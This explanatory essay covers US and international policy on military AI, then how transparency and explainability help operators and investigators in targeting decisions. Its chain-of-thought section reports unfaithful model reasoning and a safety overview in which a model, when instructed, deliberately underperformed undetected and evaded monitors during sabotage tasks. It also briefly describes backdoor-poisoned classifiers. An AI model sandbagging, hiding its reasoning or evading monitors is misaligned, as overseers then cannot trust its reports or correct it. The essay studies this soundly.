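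All three lists depend heavily on the word "appropriate", so one set of principles can cover both a payroll program and a missile. But the force that uses a system also decides what is appropriate for it, so an outsider will find it hard to show that the force has broken its own rule.

### What "responsible" means to each author

If the brigade's battery fired at the launcher in the orchard and killed the family in the farmhouse, an investigator applying the American principle of 2020 would ask whether the staff had used appropriate judgment and care. Under that principle, the staff would remain responsible even if the detector had missed the house.

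NATO's ministers went further by requiring "clear human responsibility" so that someone is accountable. The investigator could therefore find fault if the intelligence officer, the artillery officer and the commander had each reasonably believed that one of the others was supposed to check the house.

The UK Ministry of Defence wants it to be clear who is responsible for a system and how people control it throughout its life. An investigator can look for evidence of this before any attack, such as a document that names the person who can stop the system and describes how. This makes the British version the easiest of the three to check, and a general promise is least likely to satisfy it.

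The three lists help establish who should have done what, but none of them creates a court or a penalty. Punishment depends on military discipline and the law.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the word a fourth meaning in a January 2026 speech. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. This definition covers the product and the legality of its use. An investigator at the farmhouse could ask whether the detector was accurate and whether the attack was lawful, but the definition would not help her find out who should have looked for the family.

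### Turning "governable" into requirements

Of the American principles, "governable" is the closest to an engineering requirement. Suppose a company is building a small armed drone for the brigade. The drone searches an area for rocket launchers, shows its operator what it finds, and dives at a launcher if she approves. The engineers have to turn each phrase of the principle into something they can build and test.

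| Phrase in the principle | A possible requirement | What the engineers must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Intended functions | The drone attacks only an approved launcher inside a marked area | Whether approval lapses if the launcher drives off and stops beside a school |
| Detect unintended consequences | It detects people within 50 metres of the target | How many people it may miss, and what to do about people indoors |
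| Avoid them | It pulls out of its dive if someone appears | Whether the operator or the software decides, and how many false alarms are acceptable |
| Disengage or deactivate | It flies home on command | Where it goes with a live warhead if it has lost its radio link |
| Unintended behaviour | The force grounds every drone of this type after two attacks on the wrong kind of vehicle | Whether two errors mean the same in ten attacks as in a thousand |

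A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the drone dives at 50 metres per second. The operator needs three seconds to notice a person and press "abort", the radio link adds two seconds, and the drone takes one more to pull out. It travels 300 metres in those six seconds. If its camera cannot show a person clearly until it is 200 metres away, the drone cannot pull out in time, even if the abort button works.

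The engineers could slow the dive to 30 metres per second. The drone would then need only 180 metres to abort, but the enemy would have more time to shoot it down. Or the engineers could let software abort the dive. If the software took half a second to recognise a person, the drone would need only 75 metres at full speed, but it might abandon good attacks after mistaking a scarecrow for a person.

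All these drones, including the one with the useless button, have some means of disengaging, so a supplier could truthfully call any of them governable. The numbers are the only way to tell which drones would spare the person.

The principle also does not specify who or what should be able to stop the system. The board's 2019 proposal called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", but the department left out "human or automated" when it adopted the list. The adopted version allows both methods but does not require engineers to consider either.

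The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would settle some of these questions. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Under the bill, a drone that lost its radio link could not choose and attack a target that no authorised operator had selected, but it could continue towards a launcher that an operator had already approved. Designers would have to confine each attack to a set area, period and group of targets, give operators prompt information about the quality of the data, and keep records for later review. The bill would leave the speed of the drone's dive and the acceptable number of missed people to the engineers and the officers who test their work.

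### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a new AI strategy to make the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. The 2020 principles are department policy, so the board could presumably waive requirements that rest on them alone.

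The strategy also takes a new attitude to risk. Hegseth wrote that the department runs a greater risk by moving too slowly than by accepting "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users want. His judgment may be right for software that drafts routine letters, because users can quickly correct its mistakes. It is much harder to defend for the armed drone, which could attack the wrong vehicle if it is misaligned.

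In a section of the memorandum headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth rejected both models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful and models whose makers' usage policies limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets this as a lower standard, under which military AI would have to meet only the general legal rules on the use of force, not a special requirement for "meaningful human control". However, American policy never adopted that phrase, and the January memorandum did not cancel the requirements of Directive 3000.09. Defense One has a stronger point about the principles themselves, which went beyond the law. If a contract permits every lawful use, the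 supplier cannot insist that the military meet those additional requirements.

The AI company Anthropic bars the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reports that the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to change these rules. Hours later, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department. Under the reported wording, the department may not use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction therefore depends partly on the department's own policy and could weaken if the department changed that policy.

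In his January speech Hegseth also said "gone are the days of equitable AI", and linked the phrase to diversity programmes and social justice. One of the five principles is called "equitable", but it concerns unintended bias, which is often a technical fault. If developers train a detector on pictures from one country, it may mistake another country's farm lorries for military vehicles, an error commanders would want fixed for purely military reasons.

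The Air Force still seems to accept the idea behind "equitable", at least in its training plans. Its AI strategy of April 2026 lists awareness of "the operational risks of unintended bias in data and algorithms" among the skills its AI workforce needs, though the passage does not use the word "equitable" (Department of the Air Force, 2026).

### Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government with a national security role. It replaced a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024. Trump organised the policy under four pillars:

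- Adoption means finding uses for AI, removing unnecessary barriers and giving staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation means adjusting commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and building systems internally where commercial ones won't do.
- Assurance means that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that agencies test them, and that no company can disable or materially change them without the government's knowledge and approval.
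- Accountability means that agencies do not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads answer for meeting these obligations.

The third pillar contains most of the 2020 principles' requirements for a system. Trump defined its four main terms, which can apply to the armed drone.

| Term | Definition in the memorandum | For the armed drone | Nearest principle of 2020 |
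|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It finds launchers in the daylight and weather its makers specified | Reliable |
| Robustness | It keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended conditions | It still works in smoke, or when the enemy paints a launcher to look like a bus | Reliable, in part |
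| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Engineers can make it give up an attack more readily when people are near | None |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it as needed | The operator sees it turn towards the wrong vehicle and redirects it | Governable |

These definitions partly improve on the 2020 list, which treated "reliable" as a single quality. The separate term "robustness" draws attention to conditions the designers did not plan for, which are common in war. "Steerability" also suits language models, whose makers shape their behaviour through training and instructions. But how well a steerable system behaves depends on its objectives, and the feature that makes the drone more cautious near people could also make it less cautious.

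"Controllability" is broader than the older principle, "governable", because corrective action could include changing a drone's course as well as switching it off. It is also less specific, since the older principle named disengagement and deactivation, and an engineer had to provide at least one of them. A force could now argue that retraining the software after a bad attack counts as corrective action.

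The memorandum omits explainability, transparency and traceability, and reliability does not replace them. A detector could pass every test and still give the operator no reason for its choice of vehicle, and monitoring a drone in flight does not guarantee that anyone will keep a record. The memorandum does require agencies to test their systems, so they still have a way to find faults that nobody can explain.

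The accountability pillar is also narrower than its name suggests. It gives commanders obligations concerning speech, ideological bias, surveillance, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans, but none concerning civilians at risk in an attack. Commanders must still obey the law of war, and Trump described precise operations that reduce harm to civilians as a benefit of AI, but he set no separate requirement on civilian harm.

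Critics have focused on what was lost with Biden's memorandum. EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the earlier policy came with a framework that banned certain uses, identified high-impact ones that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC also objects that Trump's text refers to the rights of "American citizens", though constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens.

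Besides the revision of Directive 3000.09, Trump ordered new policies on governance, risk and testing, some of which could restore part of what was lost. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements. That would give words such as "controllable" more force than the 2020 principles usually had, because under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy.

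### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

Neither Hegseth's January memorandum nor Trump's June one mentions the five principles, and they do not appear to have been formally rescinded. In March 2026 a Department of the Air Force web page still listed Hicks's 2021 memorandum. The principles therefore probably remain Pentagon policy, at least formally.

In practice the five principles carry much less weight. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum, so an officer who finds a conflict should expect to follow the memorandum. He has publicly rejected the name of one principle and redefined the name of another. The Air Force's April strategy has three guiding principles: preferring suppliers that allow any lawful use, developing systems quickly and in small steps, and having good data and secure systems. None of the five principles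 is among them, although the Air Force still promises "human-machine teaming that augments warfighter decision-making".

If Congress passed it, Schiff's bill would make the Pentagon's AI principles a legal standard for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The bill refers to the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so the Pentagon could not weaken the law by rewriting them. It would also require the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect.

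The United States also endorsed NATO's list of principles in 2021, and an American memorandum cannot amend that list. An American officer in a NATO headquarters may therefore work under a principle of explainability that the US president's policy does not include.

### The political declaration and the REAIM summits

In 2023 the United States tried to spread its principles abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states agree to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to give each system well-defined uses, and to be able to disengage or deactivate one that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to review weapons for legality, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to train staff in ways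 that reduce automation bias.

Sasha Baker, who then led the Pentagon's policy office, said the declaration would create a community in which states could exchange best practices, according to a Pentagon article republished by the 315th Airlift Wing. It does give officials from different countries a common vocabulary and a reason to meet, but it has no inspectors or penalties. The first version, from February 2023, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this was dropped from the November 2023 version as the declaration gained wider support.

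The United States had presented the first version at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, traces how support for these summits fell. China endorsed the joint statement in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed "Pathways to Action", which CIGI dates to 2025. Neither the United States nor China signed.

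The fall has at least two possible causes. One is that the Spanish text was meant to put the earlier summits' ideas into practice, and states often find it easier to endorse an idea than a procedure. Another is that American policy had changed a month earlier. The first would worry supporters of common rules more, because it would outlast any one government.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

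UN talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Much of the debate is about what a person must do. The British campaign group Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many states and organisations took it up. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it argued that "appropriate" should be flexible because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A commander can exercise judgment in deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, even if nobody steers it afterwards.

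Like Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", this flexible standard suits a ship under missile attack, but almost any arrangement can satisfy it. "Meaningful" is also vague, but an outsider could at least check whether a person had the knowledge, time and power that its advocates demand.

By 2026 the draft text contained the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". When the experts met in March, several states wanted to make this a binding requirement throughout a weapon's life cycle. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American representatives opposed fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

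### The wording that disappeared in September

In Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates on 1 September 2026 to adopt the current draft or a stronger one. The delegates adopted a weaker text, and the experts' last session ended early on 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on the text but had not yet made it public.

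Three weeks later the *Washington Post*, relying on anonymous sources, described how the draft had changed. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo summarises that report in *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 ‘난항’…11월 후속 논의*. American and Russian diplomats reportedly spent about 15 hours editing the draft in a closed meeting, each side with around ten legal experts. Other delegations had little more than half as many people, and the smaller ones struggled to keep up. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the *Post*'s questions.

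The *Post* reported three deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), written before the *Post*'s article, confirms two of them and reports others.

| Wording reportedly removed | *Washington Post*, as Segye Ilbo summarises it | Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Yes | Yes |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Yes |
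| Human review of targets chosen by AI before an attack | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Design and development | Not mentioned | Yes |
| International law beyond humanitarian law | Not mentioned | Yes |

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to emphasise what was deleted from the text. But it also lists what remained, including a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it considered the text good enough to start negotiations. Its account makes the first two deletions credible. The reported removal of human review is less certain because it relies solely on the *Post*'s anonymous sources.

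That third deletion would matter a great deal at the orchard. A commander who marked the area and chose the target types in the morning could claim to have exercised control and judgment even if no one reviewed the launcher before the attack.

The removal of "predictable" is especially awkward for the American position, because a commander who exercises judgment mainly before an attack has to know how the weapon will behave once he can no longer intervene. The *Post* also noted that the existing American directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions similar to those removed. The two governments may have thought the words were too vague for an international text, or that the law of war already covers them, but they have given no official explanation. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the newspaper that the United States tends to prefer voluntary guidelines to binding rules when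 it wants to keep a military advantage.

### Geneva in November

Members of the convention met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings earlier in the week. Delegates reached a compromise only after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

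Under the compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts previously had to formulate only elements of an instrument and now have to write one, but they still need the consent of the states that prevented a stronger decision.

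Those states are in a small minority. In October, in a UN General Assembly committee where no country has a veto, 163 countries had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and restore the missing words on predictability and human review. But the United States, Russia and Israel could refuse to join, as they did with the landmine treaty.

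## What do transparency and explainability require?

What transparency and explainability require depends on who needs the information. An operator with a minute to act needs a few facts she can check, while an investigator needs a full record of what the software and the people did. In one US Army experiment, a short reason from the machine made people much better at catching its mistakes, but adding one more detail undid most of the benefit. Explanations can also be wrong, and a language model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its answer.

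### One mistake, four people

Suppose a brigade's targeting software reports a rocket launcher in an orchard at dusk, gives it a score of 82 per cent and recommends an artillery attack. The vehicle is actually a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes. The developers trained the software's detector mostly on daylight images of desert roads, and hardly any of the images showed pipes. Four people have a chance to catch the mistake or find its cause.

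| Person | When | Main question | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer, who operates the software | Within 60 seconds | Is this really a launcher? | The image, the part of it that raised the score, and a warning that the detector is unreliable in poor light |
| Commander, who approves the attack | A few minutes later | What has nobody checked, and what happens if we are wrong? | Who confirmed the vehicle and how, what else it could be, the danger to the farmhouse, and the cost of waiting |
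| Engineer, who tests the detector | Months earlier | How often does it make this mistake, and in what conditions? | Error rates by light, terrain and type of vehicle, the training images, and a copy of the software to experiment on |
| Investigator | Weeks later | How did this happen? | The video frame, the score, the software version, what the screen showed, and what each person did and when |

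The officer and the investigator both need to know why the lorry scored so highly, but the investigator needs more detail. "Long tubes on the back" is enough for the officer, because she can look at the tubes herself. The investigator has to establish whether the tubes really caused the score, whether the warning about the light appeared, and whether the officer had time to read it. If designers put all of that on the officer's screen, her minute would run out before she finished reading it.

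The commander sees the recommendation only after other people have handled it. If an officer has confirmed an 82 per cent score, the commander may treat the score and her confirmation as two independent assessments, even if she based hers only on the score. He therefore needs to know what she checked as well as what she concluded.

DARPA divided users in a similar way. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a briefing on the agency's work, Turek says that developers use explanations to refine a system, service members use them to make and justify decisions, and regulators want to see that the system's decisions meet their requirements. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed six questions users ask about a machine: why it did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct an error.

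Much of this need not appear on a screen during an attack. The engineer can answer the questions about success, failure and trust from test results, so the officer could learn in training that this detector works poorly in orchards at dusk. Only the reasons for choosing this vehicle over another have to wait until the software has made its recommendation.

### The Army's transparency model

In 2014 Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model for deciding what a machine should show its operator. They called it situation awareness-based agent transparency, or SAT. An "agent" here is either a robot or a program that makes plans and recommendations. The model draws on Mica Endsley's theory that people become aware of a situation by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent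 transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes three matching levels of information:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plans. In the orchard, the screen would show that the software is tracking one vehicle, classes it as a launcher and plans to use a particular battery.
- Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account. The screen would show that the tubes raised the score, and that the software chose the battery because it is the closest one with ammunition.
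- Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of its predictions. The screen would show the expected damage to the vehicle, the danger to the farmhouse, and a warning that the classification is less certain at dusk.

The levels of the SAT model are independent, unlike the stages of awareness in Endsley's theory, each of which builds on the one before. A designer could therefore show the officer the predicted damage without showing why the software thinks the vehicle is a launcher. That would be a poor choice here, because if the vehicle were actually a lorry, an accurate prediction of what shells would do to it would not reveal the mistake.

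Level 2 is useful partly because people have information that the machine lacks. Suppose the software rules out a nearer battery because its map shows a broken bridge on the supply route, but the officer knows that engineers repaired the bridge this morning. She can tell the software to ignore the constraint if the screen lists it, but has no reason to mention the bridge if the screen shows only the recommended battery.

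The 2018 review extended the model to include information that flows from the person to the machine. A machine that learns or adapts should have some representation of the person's goals, reasoning and share of the work, and the person should be able to change the machine's priorities. The machine can influence the person's decision, but the person keeps a privileged position in the machine's decision-making.

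### What the experiments found

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of an agent giving reasons for its suggestions. They put 60 people, mostly young adults recruited through a Florida university, in charge of a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Participants watched camera feeds for threats and read messages from their command while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Over three missions, it made 18 suggestions, six of which were wrong.

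The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. RoboLeader gave the first group only its suggestions. The second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third group saw the suggestions, the reason and how old the information was.

| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Correct decisions, out of 18 | Trust in RoboLeader, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
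| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 14.10 | 58.55 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 15.70 | 54.40 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 14.70 | 61.60 |

Participants who saw only a suggestion accepted more than half of the bad ones. Adding a reason cut that share to about a fifth, without making people significantly more likely to reject good suggestions. The overall improvement in correct decisions was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither a questionnaire nor eye-tracking showed a significant difference in workload.

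RoboLeader's stated reason probably helped because participants could check it. Messages from command contained the information they needed to reject the bad suggestions, so a participant who knew that a suggestion was meant to avoid fog could compare it with those messages. The age of the information was harder to use, since fog reported an hour ago might have cleared. Wright and her colleagues concluded that ambiguous information had encouraged complacency.

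The group that caught the most mistakes also reported the least trust, although its trust score differed significantly only from that of the group shown the age of the information. A force that chose a display based on soldiers' reported trust could therefore pick the wrong one.

Two limits of the experiment matter for the orchard. The simulation paused while participants decided whether to accept a route, so no countdown was running. In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave people information about both the current route and the alternative, and the reason then had little effect on how often they accepted bad advice. Independent information about the choice may help an operator more than an explanation of the machine's reasoning.

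Other experiments tested more of the SAT model. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle while a program offered a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. The program was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Participants performed better when the screen added reasoning to the basic plan, and better still when it added projections and uncertainty. Their workload and response times did not rise.

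The 2018 review describes a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, in which participants again performed best when the screen showed uncertainty but took longer to respond. The review also cites a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, in which people used an automated classifier to identify targets. Information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors helped them classify more targets correctly, but it slowed them down and increased their workload. Of all these tasks, this one is most like the task of the officer in the orchard, so the designers of her countdown should expect her to need more time with a better display.

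Showing uncertainty did not help in every task. In another project, participants watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robotic mule that carried an infantry squad's supplies. They understood and predicted the mule's behaviour best when the display included its projections, but adding its uncertainty brought no further improvement. That may be because they only had to follow the mule's actions, whereas participants in the planning experiments had to decide whether to take the machine's advice.

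### How explanation methods work

In the convoy experiment, the researchers controlled which reasons appeared. A trained image classifier contains no list of reasons to display, so engineers have to derive explanations from its calculations or behaviour. They commonly use four kinds.

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a score. One way to make one is to cover a small patch of the image, run the classifier again, and repeat for every patch. If the launcher score falls from 82 to 30 per cent when a grey square covers the pipes, but only to 79 when it covers the cab, the map will be brightest over the pipes. Other methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

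The map shows the engineer that the detector responded to the pipes and not, for example, to the trees. But it would be just as bright over real launch tubes, so the officer cannot use it by itself to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It can only show her which part of the picture to examine, and she may mistake a bright patch in a plausible place for confirmation.

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that went into it. Suppose another program combines the image with a report that the vehicle came from a military depot. The program gives a launcher score of 10 per cent with neither fact, 50 with the tubes alone, 20 with the depot report alone, and 80 with both. The tubes add 40 points if the program receives them first and 60 if it receives them second, for an average of 50. The depot report adds 10 or 30 points, for an average of 20. The two averages add up to the full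 70-point rise from 10 to 80.

These averages are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. They treat the facts evenly, but the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of facts. Ten facts have 1,024 possible combinations, so engineers usually have to estimate the values from a sample. The values also measure only how much each fact affects the program's output, so the depot report would still get its 20 points if it were false.

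An explanation by example shows the user cases from training that resemble the new one. The officer might see three pictures of launchers, all in bright sun on open sand. She would learn that the detector had trained on few images of orchards at dusk, which neither a saliency map nor a Shapley value would show her. But the examples have to be well chosen, because three pictures that happen to look like the lorry would only make her more confident.

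Stated confidence is the simplest kind of explanation, and an engineer can test it directly. Suppose she collects 1,000 detections scored at about 82 per cent. If about 820 are launchers, the scores are well calibrated overall. But if 100 of the detections happened at dusk and only 45 of those were launchers, the score is badly misleading in the conditions the officer faces. The engineer can correct the displayed figure for dusk only if she knows that dusk matters and has enough dusk examples with known answers.

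### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, it aimed to produce models that people could understand without giving up much accuracy, and to help users trust and manage them appropriately. Researchers worked on two kinds of problem: classifying events in collections of images and other media, as an intelligence analyst might, and making decisions for autonomous systems in simulated missions. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme also needed better interfaces and an understanding of the psychology of explanation.

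The programme's teams tried three technical strategies: building a model with a structure that people can follow, changing a deep neural network so that it learns features that are easier to explain, and experimenting on an unmodified model from outside. In the third, engineers vary the inputs, watch the outputs and fit a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. This works even when the software's inner workings are secret, but the simpler model can be wrong in the unusual cases where someone wants an explanation.

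By the time of Turek's briefing, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies. Researchers supervised 1,900 of them, and the rest did the experiments on their own, for example on a website that pays people for small tasks. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

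These are summary findings from the agency that funded the research, and the briefing does not give effect sizes. But they agree with the convoy experiment, in which a reason mattered most when RoboLeader was wrong and extra information did not always help. The preference for explanations is weaker evidence, because people may like an explanation that does not help them.

In one of the programme's studies, researchers gave radiologists examples to explain how an algorithm checked for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. A doctor who understands an algorithm well enough to predict its answer still needs other evidence about the patient to judge whether that answer is right.

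Engineers saw some of the clearest gains. One technique compared the parts of an image a classifier was using with the evidence it had used in training, and corrected some of its mistakes. Accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures rose from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. Another tool helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make a particular mistake whenever a chosen pattern appears. An enemy could hide a launcher by painting such a pattern on its roof. As of September 2020, people using the tool were better at finding poisoned classifiers than automated systems alone.

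Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked in the programme, concluded that explanations must be closely tailored to the situation. Turek also reports that people trusted a self-driving car more when they could advise it as well as receive explanations. In the orchard, the officer might tell the software to treat long tubes on farm vehicles as doubtful for the rest of the evening. More trust would help only if her advice made the software more reliable.

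### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. If the river-crossing assistant recommends the eastern bridge and writes that the western one cannot carry tanks, an officer can check that claim against the engineers' report. The text is useful to her even if it does not faithfully describe how the model reached its recommendation.

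A model's written reasoning may not accurately show how it reached its answer, because most of its calculations never appear as text. Training also usually rewards good answers, and a model can produce a good answer even when its written reasoning omits something important.

An engineer can test whether the assistant's written reasoning omits something that influenced its recommendation. She gives the assistant the same reports with and without a note that the commander favours the eastern bridge. Suppose that, over many trials, it consistently recommends the western bridge without the note and the eastern one with it. If the written reasoning discusses only tank weights and river depth, it has left out the note that changed the answer. This test can expose an omission, but it cannot prove that an explanation is complete, because the engineer has to guess what to vary.

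Developers also have people or other software check a model's written reasoning for signs of a plan to break its instructions. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, helped write a paper that described this as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

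Those results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, and it saw no evidence of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. The overview therefore shows that a newer model can behave better on average while its written reasoning becomes worse evidence of what it is doing, but not that Astra usually deceives its users. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

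The model's design may add to the problem in future. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of "looped" transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more computation between one piece of text and the next, where nobody can read it. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until a model's reasoning was completely opaque, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

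A headquarters that had tested how well one model's reasoning matched its behaviour would have to repeat the test for the next model, because the result may not carry over. Armed forces that adopt new commercial models as quickly as the Pentagon now intends to would have to repeat it often.

### The Pentagon's new record-keeping rule

Traceability depends on people and software keeping records, not on how well a machine can explain its own behaviour. For example, the Pentagon instruction "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires software teams to keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

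The rule covers software that people write with the help of AI. The record becomes part of a package of evidence that the Pentagon compares to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Under the instruction, AI-generated code counts as unverified, and developers are fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. MeriTalk also reports that approved AI services must let designated authorities audit and monitor how developers use them.

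Suppose a programmer used an AI coding assistant to write the part of the targeting software that warns the officer about poor light, and a mistake in the code kept the warning from appearing on her screen. The investigator could learn from the record which models the team had used. If one of them often made that kind of mistake, engineers could look for it in other programs written with the same version of that model.

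The investigator would still need a good deal more.

| What the investigator asks | Record needed | Does the quoted requirement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI tools helped write the software? | Models and versions | Yes |
| What data did the team use to test it? | Datasets | Yes, if they were significant |
| Which version of the detector was running that evening? | A log of what was installed | No |
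| What did the detector receive and produce? | The video frame, the settings and the score | No |
| What did the officer see and do? | The contents of her screen and the time of each action | No |

It is unclear whether "generate" covers the images that the developers used to train the detector. Training produces part of the software, so a broad reading would include the images, but a narrow reading would include only the data used to produce AI-written code.

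Good records can also make up for a missing explanation. If the investigator has the original frame, the settings and the exact version of the detector, she can run it again and check whether its score for the lorry is again 82 per cent. She can then cover the pipes, brighten the picture or replace the orchard with sand to find out which change corrects the mistake. With a language model, she would also need its full input text and the settings that control how it selects each piece of its answer. If the supplier has since withdrawn that version, she may be unable to repeat the test.

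### Explanations or tested performance?

The best argument for requiring explanations is that tests cannot cover everything. Suppose the engineer shows the detector 300 farm vehicles and it mistakes none of them for a launcher. That is encouraging, but a detector that mistakes 1 per cent of farm vehicles for launchers would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.99^300). If none of the 300 vehicles carried pipes at dusk, the test is even weaker evidence about the orchard case. If the detector gives a reason that the officer can check, she may catch a mistake that no engineer foresaw.

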